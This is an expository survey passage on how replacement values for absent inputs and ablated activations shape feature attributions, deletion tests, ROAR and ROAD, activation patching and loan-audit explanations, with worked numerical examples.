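Lu compared language-model samples with replacements drawn at random from the dataset. The random replacements gave better explanations on three of five datasets, including both sets of reviews, even though they ignore the surrounding words. Training the language model further on text from the same datasets significantly improved its explanations, so part of the problem was that the model had been poorly fitted to the data. The tests used for these comparisons replaced words with padding, and Lu reports similar results when the tests deleted the words instead.

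Neither rule produced rankings that resembled a person's. On 83 film reviews, the average rank correlation with a human researcher's ranking was 0.10 for random replacements and 0.12 for sampled ones, where 1 is perfect agreement. Lu then gave more weight to replacement words that left BERT unsure of the class, which raised the correlations to 0.23 and 0.18. But on a dataset of spoken requests, the same change barely affected the correlation for random replacements and lowered the one for sampled replacements from 0.17 to 0.10. Agreement with a person is also weak evidence that a ranking describes BERT correctly, because BERT may use words differently from people.

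The reweighting can also violate the Dummy axiom by giving a positive attribution to a word that never affects the model. This happens because it multiplies the score without the original word by a number between 0 and 1 but leaves the score with the word unchanged.

### Replacement rules for large language models

Most large language models learn to predict the next token, and their training includes no symbol for a missing word, so researchers disagree about what to put in its place. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses a mask token and argues that this avoids unfamiliar inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) also uses a mask token, as the baseline for integrated gradients, but for a model whose training constantly included that token. The paper warns that ordinary next-token models have no such baseline, and that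 they never learned to treat zeros or padding as an absence of information. That objection seems right, and it applies equally to a mask token that appeared rarely or never in a model's training.

These models have at least been trained on the end-of-sequence token, which marks where a text stops. *DeltaTrace* (2026) uses it as the reference for absent prompt tokens and divides the resulting change in a response's log-probability among them. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) includes a method that replaces whole sentences with end-of-sequence tokens. But the models were trained on the token as an ending, so a prompt with several of them in the middle is still unusual.

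*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) avoids end-of-sequence tokens where it can, because they can act as attention sinks, which attract a large share of a model's attention whatever the text is about. The paper reports one of the few direct comparisons of replacement rules on large language models. Its main experiment scored attribution methods by replacing selected tokens with zeros, and a second run replaced them with padding. Under padding, one of the paper's own methods had the best or joint-best average in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. For LLaMA and Qwen models, the ranking against rival methods was the same under both rules.

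This is encouraging, but both rules insert something meaningless, so the test does not show what would happen with plausible words. It also varied only the scoring, not the attributions. Qwen uses the same token for padding and for the end of a sequence, so the test could not avoid a possible attention sink there.

ReAGent, a 2024 method, replaces each token with plausible alternatives from the language model RoBERTa and measures how the next-token probability changes. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) includes ReAGent in its comparisons and warns that the results of deletion tests depend on whether words are masked or replaced. It recommends comparing methods only under identical perturbations.

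Models that take both images and text need a rule for hiding inputs that works for both. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, hide image regions and question words through the attention mask to find out when a model answers from habit, for example by calling a banana yellow when the picture shows another colour. Their value function measures how far the visible tokens move the answer towards the one the model gives from text alone, and they combine the resulting Shapley values into a bias score.

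Across nine models, the score distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.835 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) on images that contradict common sense. The AUROC was only 0.631 and 0.640 for one of the models on two sets of ordinary photographs. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues also fine-tuned eight models to lower a simplified version of the score. This raised accuracy on the unusual images by an average of 4.5 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. This is good evidence that the attributions capture something real about the models, but not that attention masking is the best replacement rule.

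The size of the deleted unit also matters. *TabSHAP* (2026), which explains language models that read table rows as text, gives the example of deleting the "5" from "Age: 50". The prompt then contains an age of 0, and the model may respond to that absurd value instead of to a missing age. The method therefore omits the whole field, including its label. In a loan application, omitting "income: 40000" avoids inventing a salary, but the model then receives an application with no stated income, which it may well treat as a bad sign.

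## Tests that score explanations by perturbing inputs

Researchers rarely know which pixels or words a large network relies on, so they usually judge an explanation by perturbing the input a second time. They remove the features that the explanation ranks highest, and the more the output changes, the better they rate the explanation. But the test also needs a rule for replacing the removed features, and explanations built with the same rule can score better because of it.

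### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve tracks the model's score for its original answer as a researcher removes features from highest-ranked to lowest. The score falls early if the explanation is good, so a smaller area under the curve is better. An insertion curve starts with every feature removed and restores them in the same order, so a larger area is better.

Take the edge detector from the previous section, $f=x_1(1-x_2)$, and the input (1, 0), which scores 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the left pixel with a black baseline and to the right pixel with a white one. Deleting the pixels in each order gives these scores and areas:

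| Fill used by the test | Black-baseline explanation (left pixel first) | White-baseline explanation (right pixel first) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1, 0, 0 (area 0.25) | 1, 1, 0 (area 0.75) |
| White | 1, 1, 0 (area 0.75) | 1, 0, 0 (area 0.25) |
| Mid-grey | 1, 0.5, 0.25 (area 0.56) | 1, 0.5, 0.25 (area 0.56) |

Each explanation scores better when the test uses that explanation's own baseline as the fill, because painting a black pixel black changes nothing. The ranking from insertion curves reverses in the same way. The tie under mid-grey is the fair result, since the detector depends on both pixels equally.

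Some researchers avoid this overlap. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) fills removed pixels with the dataset's mean colour so that the test does not match the black baseline of integrated gradients. Sarpong and Commey point out that testing whether attributions add up to the change in the model's output is even more plainly circular, because any method designed to satisfy that equation passes automatically.

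The order of removal matters too. A researcher can remove the least important features first, and a good explanation then keeps the score high for longer. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, compared three explanation methods in both orders. When they filled the gaps from random training images, integrated gradients ranked best if the most important features were removed first and worst if the least important were. When they filled the gaps with a diffusion model, the two rankings swapped. They propose scoring each method by the area between its two curves, and found that this ranked methods consistently across 40 ways of removing features. This measure would not help with the edge detector, where the black-baseline explanation would score +0.5 under a black fill and −0.5 under a white one.

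A bad fill can also make a test uninformative. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested explanations of a network that classifies breast MRI scans. With black patches, the deletion areas of six methods ranged from 0.346 to 0.358, while removing patches in random order gave 0.355. When they hid patches through the attention mask instead, the methods scored between 0.336 and 0.417 and random order scored 0.512. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement rule. Their results suggest a weaker dependence, because the same two methods led under all four rules they tried and mainly near-ties changed order.

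Deletion and insertion can also disagree because they test different claims. Suppose a classifier scores how negative a review is by adding 0.6 if it contains "dull" or "boring" (or both) and 0.3 if it contains "slow". A review with all three words scores 0.9. Keeping only "dull" gives 0.6 and keeping only "slow" gives 0.3, so "dull" ranks higher on insertion. But "slow" ranks higher on deletion, since removing it lowers the score to 0.6, while removing "dull" changes nothing because "boring" remains. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that such conflicts are not measurement errors. A list of important words could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, and we can choose which claim to test only by considering how the explanation will be used.

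Tests with so many open choices can be abused. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows that seemingly harmless changes to a test's settings can greatly alter the results, and proposes ranking explanation methods across many settings instead of one.

### Retraining the model: ROAR

A large drop in a deletion test may mean only that the network has never seen images with holes in them. Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, try to rule this out by retraining. (This is not the Hooker of Hooker and Mentch.) Their method, ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

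1. Compute the explanation for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels, taking the highest-ranked first, with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

Lower accuracy after retraining means a better explanation. A control experiment on ImageNet showed why retraining is needed. When 90% of the pixels were removed at random, a network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.5%. Most of the drop therefore came from the images being unfamiliar to the network rather than from lost information.

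Hooker and colleagues then found that three popular methods, including integrated gradients, did worse than random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which both combine explanations of several noisy copies of an image, did far better.

The main objection to ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that it tests a different model from the one being explained. Suppose the outcome a bank wants to predict depends only on income, but its model uses only spending, which has a 0.95 correlation with income. If a researcher removes spending and retrains, the new model uses income and predicts perfectly. If she removes income instead, the new model has to use spending and explains only 90% of the variance. ROAR therefore gives a higher score to an explanation that names income, which the bank's model ignores, than to one that names spending.

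For models that explicitly select features, Hooker and colleagues advise removing the ignored features before retraining. These features are easy to identify in a linear model because their coefficients are zero, but in a neural network, the explanation is supposed to identify them. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds a dataset's key features.

### Disguising the gaps: ROAD

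Retraining can also give a correct explanation a bad score. If an explanation correctly marks an object on the left of an image, removing the object leaves a hole on the left, and the retrained network can learn to predict the label from the hole's position. Its accuracy then stays high, which the test counts against the explanation.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured this leak on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on the masks alone, which show only where pixels were removed. The network reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from one explanation method, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

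Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the gaps harder to recognise. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting the four adjacent pixels by 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones by 1/12 each. Since some neighbours may be missing too, it solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise and runs the original network without retraining.

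With a fixed fill colour and no retraining, the correlation between the two removal orders' rankings of eight explanation methods was 0.01. With ROAD it was 0.58. Adding retraining to ROAD barely changed the rankings, so Rong and colleagues left it out, which cut the time to test one method from 78 minutes to 33 seconds. ROAD also tests the model that the explanation describes, which is an advantage over retraining.

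But two tests can agree and both be wrong. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that ROAR and ROAD both reward smoothing a finished attribution map, which cannot add information about the network. Two kinds of smoothing improved the ROAR score in 74 and 76 of 81 comparisons, and the ROAD score in 76 and 78.

The likely cause is that smoothing makes the removed pixels clump together. On photographs of birds, a retrained network had 71% accuracy when a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28% when a random rectangle of the same area was removed, although neither choice of pixels depended on the model. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, so part of those methods' success may have come from the shape of what they removed.

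### Fine-tuning on random masks: F-Fidelity

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the network on inputs with random parts hidden, up to a fixed share of the input, so that the copy learns to cope with missing pieces. To score an explanation, it hides a random selection of the explanation's top-ranked features, never exceeding that share. If the limit is 10% and an explanation picks out 400 of an image's 1,000 patches, the test hides at most 100 of them at a time. The fine-tuning masks do not depend on any explanation, so they cannot leak the class as ROAR's can, and the same fine-tuned copy can be used to score every explanation method.

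Zheng and colleagues checked the tests by adding increasing amounts of noise to an explanation, which gave them a series of explanations in a known order of quality. They then measured how well each test recovered that order. For Grad-CAM explanations on a set of small photographs, on a scale where 1 is the correct order and −1 its exact reverse, F-Fidelity scored 0.60, an ordinary deletion test −0.81 and ROAR −0.99. All three recovered the correct order when they kept the top-ranked features and removed the others. On short film reviews, the ordinary deletion test already recovered the order perfectly.

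This is good evidence that F-Fidelity can detect damage to an explanation, but weaker evidence about comparisons between methods that use different baselines, where the circularity arises. The test also scores a fine-tuned copy of the model, which may not rely on quite the same features as the original.

A developer can remove that mismatch by fine-tuning a model on masked inputs, then deploying, explaining and testing that same model. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) did this with the language model RoBERTa and found no loss of performance on 16 datasets. This approach does not help an auditor whose client has already deployed a different model.

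### A test with human analysts

None of these scores measures whether an explanation helps its reader. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested this for eight kinds of Shapley value. Six differ only in where they get values for the absent features: a baseline of zeros, a baseline of averages, uniform draws, interventional draws, the product of marginals, or conditional draws. Of the other two, one uses altered inputs that reach a chosen outcome, and the other uses real rows whose predictions fall in a chosen range.

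The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases. The cases came from five datasets on maternal health, credit, income and card fraud, with two models for each dataset. Participants saw the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four largest attributions and short sentences generated from those attributions. They then decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. Some cases had no explanation, for comparison.

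No variant reliably made decisions more accurate, but several raised confidence. Conditional values multiplied the odds of a higher confidence rating by 1.58 compared with no explanation. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk that explanations make people trust a model more without getting better at judging it.

The quantitative scores did not predict the participants' ratings of clarity:

| Variant | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Odds of a "clear" rating, relative to average |
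|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zeros | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Interventional | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Product of marginals | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 |
| Rows with chosen predictions | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 |

The zero baseline had the best deletion score of the eight variants and the worst clarity rating. The variant with the best insertion score was among the most confusing. The deletion score in this study measures how uncertain the model becomes as features are removed. The researchers do not specify in their definition of the score what replaces those features. If they used zeros, the zero baseline had the same advantage as the black baseline in the edge-detector example.

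Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conjecture that participants found the product of marginals clearest because explanations true to the model may be easier to follow than ones based on complex distributions. This can't be the whole reason, because the baseline of zeros is equally true to the model in that sense, and participants found it the most confusing. The product of marginals' lead over interventional values is also uncertain, since the gap is only about one and a half standard errors if the two estimates are independent.

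A "clear" rating is also weak evidence of correctness, because participants could not check the attributions. A chart that always showed income and debt as the main factors might be clear whatever the model did. To produce explanations quickly, the researchers trained networks to approximate each variant, then compared the results with slower, more exact calculations. The approximation identified the correct top feature 63% of the time for conditional values and 53% for the variant based on altered inputs. These were the two least accurate approximations, yet they raised participants' confidence the most.

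### Models whose mechanism is known

Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by generating data in which they know which features are informative. Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the outcome, and ranked those four last. In an ordinary deletion test, accuracy soon fell, which made this worst possible ranking look good. Under ROAR, accuracy stayed level until the uninformative features, 75% of the total, had been removed. But even when researchers know which features are informative, they still don't know which ones a trained model uses.

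*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduces images of artificial birds whose body parts can be removed individually. It compares the model's response to a missing part with the importance that an explanation gives that part. An image without a wing is much more natural than one with a black square over the wing, but removing the wing is still only one possible perturbation, and swapping in a different wing would test something else.

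A model can have more than one correct set of attributions, even when a researcher wrote the model herself. The formula of the income-only loan model is known, yet interventional and conditional draws give different attributions, each correct for its own distribution. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues therefore calculated a separate reference for each Shapley variant. The formula alone is enough to check whether a model uses a feature, but not to determine which of two used features matters more. In the loan score based on income and debt, the more important feature depended on how widely incomes varied. A benchmark that accepts only one answer has to specify the distribution for which that answer is correct. Otherwise, a method can score poorly even though its attributions are correct for a different distribution.

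## Replacing a network's internal activations

Researchers who want to know how a network arrives at its answer also perturb its activations, and they have to choose replacement values just as they do for inputs. An activation is the output, usually a list of numbers, that one part of the network, called a component, computes for a particular input. In a language model, the components are mainly attention heads, which move information from one token to another, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. A circuit is a set of components, sometimes with the connections between them, that produces a particular behaviour.

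Ablation means replacing an activation to see how the output changes. The later layers still need input, so ablation has to supply some value in place of the original.

| Method | What replaces the activation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | Does the behaviour need anything from this component, even a constant? |
| Mean ablation | The component's average over a dataset | Does the behaviour need the part that varies between inputs? |
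| Resample ablation | The component's activation on another input, drawn at random | The same, using a value that the component really produces |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that harms the predictions least | How well could the model do without information from this component? |
| Patching from a matched prompt | The component's activation on a prompt that differs in one chosen respect | Does the component carry the information that separates the two prompts? |

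Suppose a component always outputs 5, and the network adds this to a sum. Zero ablation replaces the 5 with 0, which lowers the sum by 5 on every input, so the component looks vital. Mean ablation replaces the 5 with its mean, which is also 5, so nothing changes and the component looks irrelevant. Both results are correct, because the network depends on the 5 but the component carries no information about the input.

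Two other components show how the remaining methods can differ. Each outputs −1 or +1 equally often, but the network squares the second one's output before adding it. The table gives the mean squared change in the network's output.

| Component | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5, added | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 or +1, added | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 or +1, squared and then added | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

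Resampling doubles the figure in the second row because the replacement varies as well as the original output. In the third row, the square of the component's output is always 1, so which of its two values it outputs makes no difference. Zero and mean ablation make the component look important only because they insert a 0, which it never outputs.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe a case much like the constant 5 in a tiny network that the program Tracr compiled from a known algorithm. The algorithm computes the proportion of x's so far in a string. One connection in the network carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every string. The connection therefore counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not under resampling, which preserves it. Earlier researchers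 had tested three circuit-finding algorithms that use resampling, but compared their results with the zero-ablation circuit, and all three fell short. When the results were compared with the resampling circuit instead, and two of the algorithms were adapted to test connections individually, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

### Patching from a matched prompt

To complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", a language model has to represent the language, the landmark and the kind of fact required. Zeroing a component can disrupt any of these. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains how replacing activations with those from a second prompt can isolate one of them. Activations from "The Louvre is in" locate the components that deal with the landmark, and those from an Italian version of the first prompt locate the components that deal with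 the language. The second prompt works like a baseline, since patching cannot detect a component that responds only to what the two prompts share.

The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Noising runs the original prompt with one activation from the altered prompt and tests whether the original activation was necessary. Denoising runs the altered prompt with one activation from the original prompt and tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour. If either of two components can produce the answer on its own, noising them one at a time finds neither, but denoising finds both. If the answer needs both components, noising finds both and denoising finds neither. Deletion and insertion tests disagreed about "dull" and "boring" for the same reason.

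Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure this disagreement. Let $Y(p,m)$ be the output when the network runs on prompt $p$ and one component's activation comes from prompt $m$, with $c$ for the original prompt and $k$ for the altered one. The noising effect minus the denoising effect is

$$Y(c,c)-Y(c,k)-Y(k,c)+Y(k,k).$$

The same calculation gave an interaction of −15 between income and debt in the two-feature loan model. Denoising measures what the component contributes when it is added before the rest of the network, and noising measures what it contributes when it is added after. A Shapley value would average the two.

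The interaction is small if the prompts produce similar activations. In GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, noising and denoising ranked attention heads almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.996) on a grammar task whose prompts differ by one word.

Agreement was much weaker on the field's standard test case, indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right answer is "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to a circuit of 26 heads, including "name movers" that copy the answer to the output. When the altered prompts used three unrelated names, the rank correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. A head's effect here is the change in the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. One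 name mover in GPT-2 small ranked first under denoising, with an effect of 2.58, but twelfth under noising, with an effect of 0.29.

### Noise or another name

A researcher can also corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the numbers that represent its key words. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this with replacing the words themselves, for example changing "The Eiffel Tower" to "The Colosseum".

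Zhang and Nanda first tested GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts. They corrupted the subject of each prompt, then restored the original activations of several neighbouring MLP layers at a time. When they corrupted the subject with noise, the restored performance peaked clearly around layer 16, in line with an influential earlier claim that models recall facts in their early-middle MLP layers. The peak was far less visible when they used replacement instead. It was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement, depending on how many layers they restored together. Zhang and Nanda do not conclude that the noise results are wrong, and replacement gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks in another model.

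Zhang and Nanda have better evidence against noise from the name task. On 500 ordinary prompts, the name movers gave 0.58 of their attention on average to the right name. Replacing the repeated name with the other one made these heads attend to the new right answer in the same way. Noise left their attention split between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda then restored a group of earlier heads that largely control the name movers. This recovered the whole logit difference after replacement but only 49% of it after noise, so noise probably disrupted more than the information it was meant to remove.

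The output measure also affected which heads Zhang and Nanda found. Two heads in the circuit push the model towards the wrong name. After replacement, the probability of the original answer was only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the average, which here required a fall of 0.027. One of the two heads lowered the probability by 0.022 and went undetected. They detected both heads when they used logit difference, which can fall below zero.

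### How the ablation changes a circuit's score

To check a proposed circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. For the name task, this measure, called faithfulness, is the ablated model's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation on whole heads and reported 87%.

Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways. When they ablated individual connections, which is how Wang and colleagues had specified the circuit, the median score was well over 100%, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and some combinations of choices gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit favoured the wrong name. Scores were also substantially higher when they calculated a percentage for each prompt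 and then averaged, instead of averaging the logit differences first as Wang and colleagues had. A few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent, so a circuit can have a good average score and still fit many prompts badly.

A circuit for recalling which sport an athlete plays shows why resampling can reduce accuracy more than mean ablation. Mean ablation of the entire model left accuracy at about 33%, the rate for guessing among three sports. Resampling left it at 0% because each replacement activation came from an athlete in a different sport, which replaced information about the correct sport with information about a wrong one.

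Ablating more of a network can do less damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 circuit heads with those from prompts containing unrelated names, and the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they replaced the outputs of all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is intact but push towards the wrong name when it is ablated. A faithfulness score leaves the circuit intact, so it measures only the first effect.

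Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. In the name example, zero ablation requires the circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all. Mean ablation over similar prompts leaves that part in place and tests only what determines which name the model outputs. Miller and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure, which makes the published scores hard to compare.

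### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which a replacement can do harm. Deletion removes information that the model needs. Spoofing inserts misleading information, such as another athlete's sport, or a value that conflicts with the other activations. They want to measure deletion alone, so they choose the constant

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathcal{L}(M(X,a),\,M(X))\bigr],$$

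where $M(X)$ is the model's ordinary prediction, $M(X,a)$ is its prediction with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference. In practice they start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent.

No replacement chosen independently of the input can have a lower expected loss than the best constant, because the loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from constants. Li and Janson therefore attribute all the extra loss from zero, mean or resample ablation to spoofing. For the median component on the name task in GPT-2 small, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling.

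Optimal ablation gives a lower loss by definition, so these percentages show how much the choice matters but not that optimal ablation ranks components better. To test the rankings, Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with one from matched prompts. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. They also searched for circuits as small as the one that Wang and colleagues had traced by hand. The best circuit had a loss 29% lower than the hand-traced one under optimal ablation, while even smaller circuits had losses 84–85% lower under the other methods. If the manual work found roughly the right components, the smaller gap favours optimal ablation.

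They also used optimal ablation to remove the subject from factual prompts. Restoring a block of five attention layers in GPT-2 XL then recovered up to 42.6% of the lost probability of the right answer, compared with at most 20.2% when noise was used to remove the subject. Restoring layers that probably matter little recovered less with optimal ablation than with noise. For blocks centred on layers 15–23, the average was 1.7% with optimal ablation and 7.0% with noise.

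However, the optimal constant may be a value that the component never produces. For the component that outputs −1 or +1 and feeds a sum, the optimal constant is 0.

### Activations outside the natural range

Patching from a real prompt can also create states that the network never reaches on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose a pair of activations always lies within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first number from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues also tested three common kinds of intervention on real networks, and all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

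Many conclusions still hold if this divergence doesn't change what the later layers compute. For example, if the next layer computes only $h_1+h_2$, raising $h_1$ by 3 and lowering $h_2$ by 3 changes nothing downstream, however unusual the new pair is. But the divergence would matter to someone studying how the layer uses $h_1$ alone.

The damaging kind activates a pathway that natural inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with three units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive:

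$$u_1=\max(0,\ 0.75h_1+0.25h_2+0.5h_4-0.5),$$

$$u_2=\max(0,\ h_2-0.5),\qquad u_3=\max(0,\ h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4).$$

The network predicts class A if the sum of the units is positive. Class A inputs produce the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), which switch on $u_1$ or $u_2$. Class B inputs produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1), which switch on none of the units. No natural input switches on $u_3$.

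A researcher now adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a class B activation to test whether this direction represents class A. The activation (0, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network switches to class A, as she predicted, but only because $u_3$ rises to 0.5 while the other two units stay at zero. The second class B activation also switches to class A, but through $u_1$, which natural class A inputs do use. She could not distinguish these two cases using only the outputs.

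Such a pathway can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, which depends on $u_3$ and on a number supplied by the context. After the intervention, the network predicts class C when that number exceeds 0.75, whereas on natural inputs it never predicts class C when the number is below 1. A test that kept the number below 0.75 would miss the change.

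### Detecting the wrong mechanism

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) studied how to detect such cases by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt. By switching them off, Liu and Chen could identify exactly which interventions had worked only because of the pathways.

Distance from natural activations failed as a warning sign that an intervention had succeeded through a planted pathway. On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", two standard distance measures had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. Interventions that succeeded through the planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than those that succeeded by the normal route.

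Checking the effects on later neurons worked better. Liu and Chen forced each later neuron back into the range it covers in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. The AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway drove individual neurons outside their ranges. But it fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, as with the 22-year-old who has 38 years in the same job.

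Hidden pathways particularly affected distributed alignment search, which trains an intervention to produce the output that a hypothesis predicts. On the pronoun task, 81–100% of its successes went through the planted pathways when these drove neurons outside their ranges. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers cut that share to under 5%. Optimal ablation also searches for a value that gives a desired result, so it is worth testing for the same weakness.

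Liu and Chen found much less reason for concern in unmodified models, where at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their natural ranges. The exception was a version of distributed alignment search that could not use the directions most likely to carry the real signal. In one model, about 30% of its successes on a grammar task looked suspicious. The low figure for standard interventions is reassuring only about individual neurons, because the same check caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases that relied on unnatural combinations of activations.

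### What a component can do and what it normally does

Even an intervention outside the usual range shows how the network responds to it. In the three-unit example, adding the vector to (0, 0, 1, 0) causes the network to predict class A. Someone who plans to control the model by adding that vector needs to know this, and it doesn't matter to her that the effect runs through $u_3$. Grant and colleagues accept that whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim. So do Liu and Chen, who say that unnatural activity may be acceptable if the claim is only that an internal change is sufficient to control behaviour.

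The experiment does not support the separate claim that natural class A inputs work this way, because those inputs never use $u_3$. To show what a component normally does, a researcher needs evidence that the intervention works through activity that also occurs in natural runs. Her conclusion also applies only to the kinds of prompts she tested, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out.

Even with natural replacement values, ablation can also understate a component's normal role. Some attention heads do little until another head is ablated, then take over part of its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this compensation made up about 70% of the lost effect. A head that normally adds 1 to the logit difference would then appear to add only 0.3.

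A component's effect may also depend on what the rest of the network is doing. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) ask whether a head that adds 0.5 to the logit difference would still do so after an earlier head changed. Patching one head at a time generally cannot answer this, because the later head recomputes its output when the earlier one changes, so the researcher never sees the two vary separately. Kadu and colleagues therefore changed the earlier head while holding the later one at either its original output or a replacement. For one such pair in the name circuit, the later head's effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. When they repeated the test on 24 new prompts, the results met the limits they had set in advance for all eight sentence templates. They still call the result exploratory, partly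 because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

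## Choosing the distribution to fit the audit's question

An auditor usually starts with someone else's question. A rejected applicant wants to know why, a regulator suspects discrimination, or the bank's managers want to know why approvals have risen. Each question implies a different comparison, so an attribution that correctly answers one can mislead about another.

| Question | Suitable perturbation distribution | Mistake that another choice invites |
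|---|---|---|
| Why did the bank refuse this applicant? | Background data from a stated comparison group, such as all applicants | A baseline of zeros counts any income in her favour, so it can only blame her debt |
| Does the model use a protected attribute? | Each real application with only that field changed | Conditional draws can implicate an attribute the model never reads |
| Does another input act as a proxy for the attribute? | Conditional draws, or real applications compared across groups | Interventional draws give the attribute zero, which can look like proof of equal treatment |
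| How does the model behave on today's applicants? | Complete recent applications | Old training data can make a debt look high when it is now below average |
| How does the model behave on unusual inputs? | Inputs chosen to cover likely errors and rare cases | Ordinary applications never trigger the fault, so the model looks sound |

### Why the bank refused this applicant

Suppose a bank calculates its score as 0.1 × income − 0.3 × debt, with both in thousands of dollars, and approves anyone who scores at least 3. One applicant earns $40,000 and owes $10,000, so she scores 1 and the bank refuses her. Because the model is linear, each feature's interventional Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between her value and the comparison group's average.

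| Comparison group | Average income | Average debt | Average score | Income's contribution | Debt's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 50 | 8 | 2.6 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Approved applicants | 55 | 2 | 4.9 | −1.5 | −2.4 |

Her income lowers her score the most when she is compared with all applicants, but her debt lowers it the most when she is compared with approved applicants. Both results are true, and because both groups consist of real people, a check for off-manifold inputs would not favour either comparison.

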